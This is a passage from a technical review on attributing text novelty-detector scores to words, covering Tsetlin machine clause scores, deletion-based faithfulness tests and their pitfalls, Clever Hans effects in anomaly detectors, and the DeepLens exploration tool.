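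On BBC Sport, "rugby" had a clause score of 3.95 with "flyhalf" but only 0.47 with "chelsea", so the scores separated the topics for these words. Word2Vec, which compares words by the contexts they occur in, rated "rugby" as more similar to "chelsea" (0.82) than to "flyhalf" (0.71). But the clause score for "particular" and "flyhalf" was 4.97, higher than for "rugby" and "flyhalf", even though "particular" belongs to neither topic. The paper shows scores for only five words per dataset.

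A high pair score means the machine often uses two words together. Unlike an interaction score, it does not measure how much the combination raised the novelty of a text.

### One score for every document

Bhattarai and colleagues set out to divide a document's novelty score among its words, but their formula for word scores does not include the novelty score. They describe the method elsewhere as "post-processing after novelty detection". The detector first flags texts, and a second machine then learns to distinguish the flagged texts from the rest. This second machine may rely on words that had no effect on the detector. For example, if the detector had no literal for "rugby", the word could not have caused a flag, but it would still top the list of word scores.

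A word also has the same score in every document, so "rugby" gets 11,144 even in a cricket report that mentions a batsman played rugby at school. The paper argues that the method takes context into account because clauses combine words, but the bags don't keep those combinations. The pair scores restore some of them, but only for the group as a whole, not for individual texts.

Another problem is that the collection of novel texts this method depends on could contain many familiar ones. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest collecting the novel texts with a detector, although their experiments use the datasets' own categories. If a detector lets 95% of familiar texts pass, and 1,000 familiar reports arrive with 20 rugby reports, it would flag about 50 familiar reports. Even if it caught all the rugby reports, they would make up only 29% of the flagged texts. The second machine would mostly learn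 how falsely flagged reports differ from the rest, unless someone removed them first.

Once that has been done, the method works well for the contrast question. A developer with several hundred confirmed rugby reports may want to know what they have in common before adding a category. The top words briefly describe the reports, and the clauses show which combinations of words the machine relies on. Anyone can check a clause by searching for texts that match it. Reading all 10,000 clauses is impractical, so the developer would still need the ranking. Training also takes much more computation than TF-IDF.

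A developer could explain why the first machine flagged a report by applying leave-one-out to its clause count, as in the four-clause example. *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines* (Blakely and Granmo, 2020) derives formulas that measure each feature's importance directly from the clauses, for a single prediction or for the whole model. The formulas' results corresponded with those of SHAP. They explain class predictions, so a developer would have to adapt them to the clause count.

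### Later work

Later research on novelty detection with Tsetlin machines has mostly scored whole inputs. *A Tsetlin Machine Framework for Universal Outlier and Novelty Detection* (2022) extends the clause-based document score to nine outlier datasets and five novelty tasks. Helin and colleagues' probability score and Saha and colleagues' clause counts also apply to a whole text or image.

Work on interpretation has continued separately. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) gives separate explanations for individual images and for whole classes. *A Tsetlin Machine-driven Intrusion Detection System for Next-Generation IoMT Security* (2026) uses readable clauses to detect attacks on networks of medical devices, but it does so by classifying traffic into known types.

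*LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) includes a pretraining stage for a "non-negated" Tsetlin machine. Such a design could make clauses easier to read, but without literals such as "not rugby", a new word could not stop a clause from matching, so deleting the word would never lower the novelty score. None of these later papers assigns novelty scores to words, and the method of Bhattarai and colleagues appears to be the only Tsetlin machine method that does.

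## Testing whether the highlighted words drive the score

Bhattarai and colleagues judged their lists of rugby words by inspection, which tests plausibility. An experiment to test faithfulness changes the highlighted words and checks whether the novelty score changes as the attribution predicts. Researchers designed most such experiments for class predictions, and several give misleading results for novelty scores.

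An attribution that satisfies completeness still needs an experimental test. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, some evaluations use completeness to measure faithfulness, but any method that satisfies it by design passes automatically. Swapping the values of "rugby" and "the" would make an attribution wrong without changing its total.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the two standard deletion tests for explanations of text classifiers. Both measure a change in the probability of the predicted class. For a novelty detector, the novelty score takes the place of that probability. If $R$ is the set of highlighted words, $x\setminus R$ the text without them and $x_R$ the highlighted words alone, then

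$$\text{comp}(R)=N(x)-N(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{suff}(R)=N(x)-N(x_R).$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words responsible for the novelty should lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should keep the score near its original value. Suppose a text scores 0.80, falls to 0.30 without the highlighted words, and scores 0.75 when only those words remain. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good results.

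Longer highlights remove more text, so researchers usually average the results over several lengths. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also removes the same number of tokens for every method, since methods that highlight phrases would otherwise delete more than those that highlight single words. It counts how often the prediction changes instead of measuring the change in probability. The equivalent for a detector is to count how often the flag disappears, which ignores any change in the score that does not cross the threshold.

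*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reverses the definitions above, describing sufficiency as the effect of removing the top tokens and comprehensiveness as the effect of removing everything else. It therefore helps to check the formulas before comparing numbers from different papers.

### Why deletion can raise a novelty score

Removing the words that support a classifier's prediction normally lowers its confidence in that prediction. A novelty score may rise instead, because the gaps themselves look unusual. The gaps left when LIME or Shapley values remove words look unusual too. Kauffmann and colleagues make the same point about images, noting that destroying a pixel may even create evidence of novelty.

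Suppose a detector gives every football report a base score of 0.50, adds 0.20 for the unfamiliar word "scrum", and adds 0.25 if a sentence is incomplete.

| Text | Novelty score | Drop from the original |
|---|---|---|
| The referee gave a very late scrum | 0.70 | – |
| The referee gave a very late | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| The referee gave a late scrum | 0.70 | 0 |
| The referee gave a very late penalty | 0.50 | +0.20 |

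"Scrum" is the only word that makes the original look new, but deleting it raises the score. A highlight on "very" would therefore get a better comprehensiveness result than one on "scrum". Replacing "scrum" with a familiar noun lowers the score by 0.20, which is the word's real effect.

Unlike comprehensiveness, which can reject a correct highlight, sufficiency can accept a wrong one, because almost any small set of isolated words looks unlike a normal text. If "gave a" scores 0.90 on its own, its sufficiency is −0.20, which counts as an excellent result even though the two words had nothing to do with the novelty.

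The direction of the error depends on the detector. If the score is total surprisal rather than the average per token, deleting a word usually lowers it, so nearly every highlight would have positive comprehensiveness.

Some developers train detectors to treat incomplete texts as novel. In *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) make artificial out-of-distribution texts by masking the tokens related to the known categories, then use these texts to train a network that rejects unfamiliar inputs. *Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models* (2022) instead keeps the influential keywords and randomly masks the words around them. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) lists distorting phrases like this among the established ways to create out-of-distribution training examples.

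Masking the keywords is almost the same as the comprehensiveness test, and masking their context is almost the same as the sufficiency test. A detector trained on either kind of masked text has learned to give high scores to the inputs used in the corresponding test. A high score after deletion then reflects that training and is weak evidence about the original text.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how much deleting tokens increases a text's novelty. In 200 film-review sentences, they removed or replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, then computed the negative log-likelihood of each altered sentence. They counted a sentence as OOD if this value exceeded the 99th percentile for the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of altered sentences above that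 threshold for two versions of Gemma-2b, a general one trained to follow instructions and one fine-tuned to classify the reviews.

| Treatment of the selected tokens | General model, gradient norm | General model, leave-one-out | General model, kernel SHAP | Fine-tuned model, highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 | 2.3 |
| Replaced by a mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 0.5 |
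| Replaced by an unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 | 1.8 |
| Hidden from the attention layers | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 | 0.1 |
| Rewritten by Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Rewritten by Pythia-2.8B | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Rewritten by GPT-J | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

This is direct evidence about a novelty score for text, because the threshold works exactly like a likelihood detector. With the general model, deleting words made between a fifth and four fifths of ordinary sentences look novel, and the share depended heavily on which method chose the words. A deletion test that compares kernel SHAP with the gradient norm would therefore partly compare how badly each method's deletions damage the sentence.

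The fine-tuned model hardly reacted to any treatment. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to changes that do not affect its task. Deletion tests would be safer with the fine-tuned model's likelihood, but a detector whose output barely changes when half of a sentence is removed would probably also miss many changes of style.

### Responses that the model never learned

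Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that unnatural test inputs are a problem because the model never learned how to respond to them, so its response depends on accidents such as its random initial weights. An earlier objection was that nobody can tell whether a prediction changes because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues see no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the words caused the output to change.

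Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data, so the importance of every word depends on the model's arbitrary output for that token. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and Hase and colleagues call explanations that don't "socially misaligned".

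To find out which replacements for removed tokens reduce accuracy least, they trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two classification datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how much accuracy fell. Using mask tokens or blocking attention to the removed tokens worked best. Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than masking for BERT on film reviews. Filling the gaps with text from a language model and averaging the predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

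That last result seems to contradict the table above, where generated text looked far more natural than masks, but the two studies measured different things. Generated words can make a fluent sentence with a different meaning, which lowers accuracy without making the sentence look novel. BERT was also pretrained on text containing mask tokens, whereas Gemma was pretrained to predict the next token. A developer should therefore choose the replacement by measuring its effect on the detector under test, for example by altering random words in normal texts and counting how many texts are newly flagged.

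Hase and colleagues address this by adding a thinned copy of every text to the training data, with most of the tokens removed and the label unchanged. This raised accuracy on thinned texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on normal ones by an average of 0.7 points. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it also reduced the comprehensiveness of the best word sets from a random search from 55.8 to 31.6 points, so much of the original value had come from the model's reaction to unfamiliar inputs.

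*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of changing the input, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. This condition is hard to meet in novelty detection without changing the detector being studied. A developer could add texts with words removed to the normal training set, but the detector would learn to treat missing words as normal and might no longer flag a genuine text in telegraphic style. The results would also apply to the retrained detector, not the one already in use.

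Another weakness of deletion tests is that a method can optimise for them directly. Hase and colleagues compared LIME with a random search that samples sets of words and keeps the set with the best test result. Both were limited to 1,000 passes through the model. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. It won because it selected words using the same measure as the test, so a developer who finds highlights this way needs a different test to judge them.

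The model can also be tuned to the tests. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improved a model's results on both tests without changing its predictions or explanations for in-distribution texts. They exploited the differences between highlighted fragments, the remaining words and complete texts. A novelty detector is designed to recognise such differences, so its deletion results deserve at least as much suspicion.

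### Replacing words with generated text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used their natural-looking replacements to test the faithfulness of attributions for class predictions. They trained a language model, the editor, to restore texts with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, given each text's label. The test masks the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, and the editor fills the gaps to try to change the classifier's prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the test masks another 10%, up to 50% in total. The less masking an attribution method needs, the more faithful it is by this measure.

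For the fine-tuned classifier on short film reviews, with Pythia-1.4B as the editor, the gradient norm needed 33.5% on average and leave-one-out 35.5%. Kernel SHAP needed 44.1% and integrated gradients 45.7%, about the same as a random ranking (44.6%). Integrated gradients used only five steps, so it might do better with more. The averages understate the differences between methods, because a text whose prediction never changes counts as 50%.

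The three editors ranked the attribution methods similarly. With the general model, rankings from deletion and masking agreed poorly with each other and with the editors' rankings. This supports the view that unnatural inputs distort the standard tests, although the editors' agreement does not show that their ranking is correct.

An editor can also add its own bias. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that it may exploit shortcuts in the classifier and change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the highlighted words. Their results for news articles and the general model also depended on the editor. With Pythia-1.4B, kernel SHAP needed more masking than a random ranking (46.1% against 44.9%). With GPT-J, it needed less masking than any other method or a random ranking (37.2%, against 39.2% for the random ranking).

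To adapt the test to novelty scores, a developer could train the editor on in-distribution texts and measure how much its replacements lower $N(x)$. An editor trained on cricket reports might fill every gap with "wicket" and lower the score whichever words it replaced. The developer should therefore also have the same editor replace an equal number of random words. If the score falls by 0.30 for the highlighted words and by 0.25 for the random ones, only 0.05 of the drop depends on which words were replaced. As when computing attributions, the context the editor uses may still contain unfamiliar words.

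### Removing a feature's difference from every normal example

Kauffmann and colleagues avoid gaps altogether in their test for the one-class SVM. This detector's score depends only on the differences between an input and the support vectors, the borderline normal examples that it stores. Instead of deleting feature $i$, the test sets its difference from every support vector to zero at once. After this has happened to all the features in a set $S$, the score with a Gaussian kernel is

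$$N_S(x)=-\log\sum_j\alpha_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_{i\notin S}(x_i-u_{ji})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each step can only shorten the distances, so the score never rises. Once no differences remain, every exponential equals 1 and the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1, so the score is zero. A good attribution orders the features so that the score falls early.

The invented comment {idiot, page, edit} from the section on one-class models illustrates the procedure. It scored 1.380 against the support vectors {the, page, edit} and {the, page, source}. The table shows the effect of removing the differences between the comment and the support vectors, first in the order of the attributions and then in reverse. "Page" is not one of these differences, because the comment and both support vectors contain it.

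| Step | Highest attribution first | Score | Lowest attribution first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.380 | – | 1.380 |
| 1 | idiot | 0.880 | source | 1.219 |
| 2 | the | 0.380 | edit | 1.000 |
| 3 | edit | 0.219 | the | 0.500 |
| 4 | source | 0 | idiot | 0 |

Both orders end at zero, but the average score over the four steps is 0.37 for the first and 0.68 for the second.

Kauffmann and colleagues ran this test on images, not text. They cut the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into patches of 7 by 7 pixels, trained a one-class SVM on 30,000 of the patches, and added up the patch scores for each image. They compared their own attribution method, deep Taylor decomposition, with five alternatives:

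- the squared gradient of the score
- the squared difference from the nearest support vector
- the squared difference from the average pixel value
- an edge detector
- a random order

Their method lowered the score fastest for every kernel in the main comparison. The paper shows the results as curves and gives no numbers for the size of the advantage. In further tests with exponential kernels, the family that includes the Gaussian, the nearest-support-vector baseline tended to converge to the same performance.

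The test guarantees that the score falls, but it uses inputs that cannot exist. For example, after the test removes the difference for "edit", the comment matches both a support vector that contains the word and one that lacks it. Removing this difference first lowers the score from 1.380 to 1.219, whereas deleting the word itself raises it to 1.5. The test therefore cannot identify words that make a text look familiar. It also relies on the same differences from support vectors as the attribution method it favours, which puts methods that define contribution differently at a disadvantage.

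Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the Wikipedia comments that Kauffmann and colleagues used as their text example. The average-value baseline would be especially important there, because on word lists it ranks words roughly by rarity, much as their attributions do. The test also does not work for a confidence score, which has no stored examples to measure differences from.

### Planting foreign words

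A developer can also insert the novelty, so that they know its location. For example, they can add "scrum" or a whole sentence from a rugby report to a normal cricket report, then check whether the attribution ranks the insertion first.

Such a test measures plausibility unless the detector is known to use the planted words. A faithful attribution for the invented confidence detector, which did not use "rugby", would fail this test, and a method that highlights rare words would pass. In a less artificial case described by Yan and colleagues, BERT represents "am" and "is" by very similar vectors because its training emphasised meaning, so a detector that measures distances between those vectors may barely register a grammatical error.

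*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) addresses this problem with a protocol for text classifiers. The researchers insert a marker token into some of the training texts and let it determine their label. They train one model on the original data and another on the altered data, and confirm that both perform similarly on unaltered texts. They then measure accuracy on texts with the marker to confirm that the second model relies on it. After both checks, they test whether an attribution method ranks the marker first.

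A novelty detector cannot learn a foreign word in this way, because a word in its training data would no longer be foreign. The developer can instead test directly whether the detector relies on the word, by inserting "scrum" into one copy of the text and a familiar noun, such as "penalty", at the same position in another. If the copy with "scrum" scores clearly higher, the detector responds to the foreign word and not just to the insertion. If the scores are equal, the pair should not count for or against any attribution method.

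Kauffmann and colleagues used a related design with images. Their normal examples had a particular handwritten digit on the left and a blank panel on the right. When they put another digit in the blank panel, their method correctly assigned most of the novelty to that side. The one-class SVM measures distance over all pixels, so the new digit was certain to affect the score.

Passing the check for reliance proves that the method can find an isolated cause of novelty. It does not prove that the method works on a naturally novel text, where the causes may be stylistic habits spread throughout, a missing common word or two familiar words that conflict. A planted sentence is easier to find than a planted word because it usually differs in both topic and style, and a pass then shows only that the method found the right sentence. The chance of finding one planted word at random also depends on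 text length, falling from 5% in a 20-word text to 0.5% in a 200-word text.

### Randomising the detector's weights

An attribution of a trained detector should depend on what the detector learned. To test this, the developer replaces the detector's learned weights with random numbers and computes the attributions again. If the highlights barely change, they cannot explain what the detector learned. A list of rare words fails this test because it is made without the detector, so changing the weights does not change the list.

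Many text detectors have two parts that a developer can randomise separately. In a distance detector, these are the network that produces the embeddings and the category means and covariances. If randomising the means leaves the highlights unchanged, the attribution describes the network's general response to words and doesn't reflect how the detector defines normal text.

Passing this test shows only that the attribution depends on the weights. For example, reversing the sign of every value would make the attribution misleading, but it would still change when the weights did. The test can also be too lenient if the random detector produces scores on a different scale, so the developer should compare the word rankings as well as the values.

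Attribution methods can also be tested on classifiers trained on data without a real signal. *Explanation Bias is a Product* examines classifiers in a setting where neither particular words nor their positions should indicate the class. If an attribution method still favours certain words or positions, the preference probably comes from the method. A similar test for novelty would split one collection of normal texts at random, train a detector on one half and explain its scores for the other. If the method consistently highlighted the first or longest word, its highlights would be suspect.

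*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a complementary test in which researchers train a smaller model to imitate the original and compare the two models' attributions. Similar highlights suggest that the method is stable across models with similar behaviour. But the smaller model may compute the same score differently. If "scrum" and "lineout" always occur together, one model may rely on "scrum" and the other on "lineout", and both attributions would be faithful.

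### Agreement and stability

Developers without an answer key sometimes compare several attribution methods, but methods can agree perfectly and still miss the same words. Leave-one-out and gradients, for example, both assign almost nothing to redundant words. Agreement can still seem reassuring because attribution methods frequently gave inconsistent results in earlier work cited by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh.

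Disagreement between methods is equally hard to interpret, because two correct methods may disagree when they use different references. A comparison is more informative when both methods explain the same score with the same reference. Even then, agreement shows only that the result does not depend on which of the two methods is used. If they disagree, that shows only that someone needs to change the words and measure the effect on the score.

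Paraphrasing tests whether a single attribution method is stable. *Towards Transparent AI* describes a version for classifiers in which researchers substitute tokens without changing the decision, then compare the importance scores before and after. If the method highlights "scrum" in "the scrum collapsed", it should also do so in "the scrum fell apart".

For a novelty detector, the paraphrase must also leave the score nearly unchanged. Rewriting a cricket fan's tweet in newspaper style may remove the features that made it novel, in which case the highlights should move. Replacing "flyhalf" with "number ten" can have the same effect on a smaller scale, since "number" and "ten" may both be common in football reports.

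Passing this test shows that the highlights do not depend on incidental wording, but they could still be incorrect. For example, a method that always highlights the subject of the sentence would be very stable. Highlights that fail the test can still be faithful if the detector itself reacts erratically to small changes in wording.

### Class explanations outside the training domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found that deletion tests do not remain reliable on novel text, even for class predictions. They trained BERT on each of six review datasets in turn and tested it on the same dataset and on two others. They explained its predicted sentiment with five attribution methods and compared these with a random ranking. They did not study explanations of why a text was unfamiliar.

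Measured faithfulness often rose outside the training domain, although the researchers had expected it to fall. The table shows comprehensiveness for the model trained on Yelp reviews. DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Test texts | F1 of the classifier | Random ranking | DeepLift | DeepLift minus random | Scaled attention | Scaled attention minus random |
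|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Full film reviews | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

DeepLift and the random ranking both improve by exactly the same amount from Yelp reviews to film reviews, so the improvement is not evidence that DeepLift explains film reviews better. The model's predictions are probably less secure on unfamiliar texts, so masking almost anything changes them. Scaled attention was the only method that beat the random ranking in every test. The random ranking sometimes beat the other methods. With a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on grocery reviews, it scored 0.27, compared with 0.22 for plain attention and 0.25 for DeepLift.

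Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend judging each method by its margin over random highlights. The advice applies directly to novelty scores, where deletion can raise or lower the score regardless of the words chosen. Their formula does not transfer so easily:

$$\text{NormComp}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\setminus R)\big)}{\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid \varnothing)\big)},$$

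where $\hat y$ is the predicted category and $\varnothing$ an empty input. With a novelty score in place of the probability, the numerator would turn every rise after deletion into zero and so hide the main problem. The denominator can be zero as well. The invented cricket-and-football detector scored its rugby sentence at 0.30 and an empty text at 0.50, which leaves nothing to divide by.

They also tested classifiers that first select some of the words and then predict from those words alone. Outside the training domain, these performed about as well as classifiers that use the full text. A novelty detector of this type would make clear which words it had scored, but a selector trained on normal texts might discard the unfamiliar words before the detector scored them.

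### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent text benchmarks still focus on class predictions. *DeepFaith* (2025) applies ten faithfulness measures to classifiers of film reviews and news. Feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and records the change, had an average rank that varied from 5.1 to 8.5 across the four text tests. A method's rank in such a benchmark is therefore a weak guide to how it would perform on another model, let alone on another kind of score.

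Novelty attributions have been tested on other kinds of data. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) evaluates them on tables, using synthetic anomalies with known causes and deletion tests on 33 real datasets. For an isolation forest, the values read directly from the decision trees identified the known causes no better than chance (AUROC of 0.498 and 0.499). The equivalent values for ECOD, a detector that looks for extreme measurements, did much better. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) found that, for three of the best time-series detectors, the scores for individual measurements located the anomalous one about as well as random guessing. In both studies, a detector could recognise anomalies well even when its internal scores did not show where they were.

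No benchmark appears to measure whether word attributions are faithful to a text detector's novelty score. Xiao and Fan built their 14 test collections from ordinary classification datasets, for instance by treating positive reviews as normal and negative ones as anomalous. The labels apply to whole documents, so they don't identify which words make a document anomalous.

The nearest alternatives are the labelled tokens that Yan and colleagues used and the similar task in *DiFA*, which covers malformed words, odd punctuation and inconsistencies of meaning. Both measure whether a detector's token scores identify the tokens labelled as anomalous. To test faithfulness as well, an evaluator could restore the original wording of a corrupted text message, one garbled string at a time, and check whether the message's score falls most when the string with the highest token score is restored.

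## What highlights have revealed about detectors and how people use them

Once an attribution method has passed tests like these, a developer can use it to inspect the detector. A detector may flag the right inputs because of features unrelated to what makes them novel, and its accuracy alone will not reveal this. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's gestures. The two studies that looked for the effect in novelty detectors both used images, not text.

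### Right flags for the wrong reasons

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of detector on two image collections. One contains handwritten digits altered in 15 ways, such as blurring or added lines. The other, MVTec, contains photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, some with defects. A kernel density estimate scores an image by its distance from the training images, much as a one-class SVM does. An autoencoder scores an image by the error in reconstructing it, and a deep one-class model scores it by distance in a network's feature space. The researchers used deep Taylor decomposition to attribute all three scores to pixels.

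Both collections come with a record of which pixels are abnormal, so the researchers could compare this record with the attributions. For each type of defect or alteration, they calculated

$$\text{Clever Hans score}=\text{AUROC}-\text{cosine similarity},$$

where the cosine similarity measures how well the positive attributions match the marked pixels. A high score means that the detector recognises abnormal images but its attributions mostly fall elsewhere. The table shows each detector's highest score on the product photographs, in percentage points. The cosine similarities follow by subtraction.

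| Detector | Product | AUROC | Cosine similarity | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

On wood, the kernel density estimate responded mainly to the grain rather than to the small holes that were the defect. One bottle had a large contamination at its centre, but the autoencoder relied on fine details near the rim. On zippers, the deep model responded more to the border between the fabric and the white background than to the gap in the zipper.

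These examples show that a detector can flag a defective image for the wrong reason, but the study doesn't report how often this happened. The Clever Hans score doesn't measure this either. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels, and the attribution is spread evenly over 25 of them and is zero everywhere else. The cosine similarity is $25/\sqrt{25\times100}=0.5$, so a detector with a perfect AUROC would have a Clever Hans score of 50 even though it used only the defect.

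In classifiers, the usual cause of the effect is a misleading correlation in the training data. Kauffmann and colleagues instead blame the structure of the detectors. In data with many dimensions, the distances from an image to all the training images become similar, and the kernel density estimate then behaves approximately like

$$N(x)\approx\|x-\bar x\|^2+\text{constant},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average training image. Wood grain differs from the average over the whole photograph, so it outweighs a few small holes. The one-class SVM for Wikipedia comments behaved similarly because of its wide bandwidth.

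The other two detectors have different weaknesses. An autoencoder may reconstruct an unfamiliar image so badly that the errors have little to do with the defect. A deep model's features may lose the differences that matter, much as BERT's embeddings may barely separate "am" from "is".

As a remedy, the researchers put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them. The deep model alone had a higher AUROC on the product photographs but stronger Clever Hans effects, and the averaged detector ranked first when they considered both. Its attributions overlapped with the defects more often but were still far from matching them.

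### What happened when the images changed

A detector that relies on the wrong features can work well until those features change. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* demonstrated this with D2Neighbors, which compares an image pixel by pixel with its nearest training images (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024). On five of the MVTec products, its F1 score was above 0.9. Its highlights fell largely on the real defects, so a quick look would have been reassuring, but part of the anomaly score came from the background.

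The researchers rewrote each image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns to find out what the detector was using in the background. This left the score unchanged but let them divide it among patterns as well as pixels. Most of the background contribution came from the finest patterns, which were unrelated to the defects.

They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs that smooths out fine detail. The table gives F1 scores before and after the change. For two detectors, it also gives results with the input blurred, which removes the fine patterns in both conditions.

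| Detector | Original | Smoother images | Original, with blur | Smoother images, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | – | – |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | – | – |
| PatchCore, a neural detector | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With squared differences, the detector missed 26% of defective items, up from 4%, even though image quality had improved. The fine patterns had been adding to every image's score, and without them many defective items fell below the threshold. This is stronger evidence than a mismatch with marked pixels, because the researchers changed the feature that the attribution had identified and performance fell as expected. Removing that feature from the detector's input then prevented most of the drop in performance.

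Something similar could happen with text. Suppose a detector flags rugby reports partly because their web pages still contain HTML tags. When someone removes the tags, the scores fall and the detector starts to miss rugby reports. The developer could spot this risk from word highlights only if the display included the tags. A developer could also add up the attributions of all tags, punctuation marks and capitalised words, since a feature that contributes little at each position may contribute a lot in total.

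Source markers caused a related problem in medical images. A classifier was trained to detect COVID-19 from embeddings of chest X-rays produced by PubMedCLIP, a pretrained model. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on images from the more varied of two sources, where it wrongly labelled 40% of the negative scans as positive. Attributing the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 scans to parts of the images showed that the model was matching written annotations on the scans.

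Many text detectors also measure distances between embeddings, so the same analysis could show whether two reports look similar because of their content or because of a shared header. Kauffmann and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend the analysis to other kinds of data, but they tested only images. Their study later appeared in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

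### Length and other shortcuts in text

No study appears to have used word attributions to catch a text novelty detector relying on such a shortcut. The clearest case in text comes from a test that controlled for length instead. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) computed a novelty score from a language model's processing of each text and used it to separate spam from ordinary messages. Its AUROC was 0.919, but fell to 0.530, little better than guessing, when the spam and ordinary messages were matched for length.

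Word highlights would probably not reveal that a detector's novelty score depends only on text length. If the score is the number of words divided by 100, deleting any word from a 50-word message lowers it from 0.50 to 0.49, so every word gets an attribution of 0.01. If a display colours only the top five words, the selection is arbitrary, but in a spam message those words may well look convincing. A developer should therefore compare scores on texts of equal length before interpreting the highlights.

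Saghir also found that a score can rank texts backwards even when its features contain useful information. On hateful texts matched for length, a linear classifier trained with labels had an AUROC of 0.644, while a distance score fitted only to normal texts had 0.444 with the same features. The hateful texts had a different centre from the normal ones but were less spread out.

Suppose, for example, that normal texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 on one axis, while hateful texts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that uses position on the axis has an AUROC of about 0.63. A score that uses distance from 0 has an AUROC of about 0.26, because most normal texts are farther from 0 than the hateful ones. A faithful attribution of the distance score would explain why a hateful text looked more ordinary than most normal texts.

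Researchers sometimes infer which features a detector uses from the kind of text it detects well. *TAD-Bench* (2025), a comparison of embedding-based detectors, attributes their strong performance on spam to explicit features such as web addresses, nonsense text and repetition. That is plausible, but the detectors could also be relying on length or another shortcut. Removing the web addresses while keeping the length constant would test whether the addresses contribute.

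### DeepLens and its highlights

Highlights can also help people explore flagged texts. Song, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *DeepLens*, an interactive tool for developers whose classifiers encounter unfamiliar text. It scores each text by softmax confidence and lets the user adjust the threshold. It groups similar texts by the classifier's internal features and shows the ten most frequent words in each group as a word cloud. The user can open a flagged text beside a familiar one and compare the highlighted words in both.

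To choose which words to highlight, DeepLens passes the text through a separate BERT model that has not been fine-tuned and records its neuron activations. It splits these into ten components, each corresponding to a group of related words, and highlights up to ten words with the highest activations in each group. This calculation doesn't use the novelty score, the classifier or the classifier's confidence.

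Retraining the classifier could therefore completely change a text's novelty score without changing the highlights. In the paper's example, a classifier trained on information technology and science flags a sports article, and DeepLens highlights "defensive" and "power play". These words help the user recognise the topic, but they don't show why the classifier had low confidence. DeepLens also discards groups containing stop words or punctuation, so it is poorly suited to showing a change of style.

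Song and colleagues tested the tool with 24 programmers, most of them graduate students. Each had 20 minutes to find types of OOD text with DeepLens and 20 minutes on a different task with a baseline version. The researchers checked the answers by hand. The table gives the average number of correct types per participant.

| Task | Types present | Baseline | DeepLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of Wikipedia texts | 10 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
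| Sentiment of reviews | 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Emotions | 4 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
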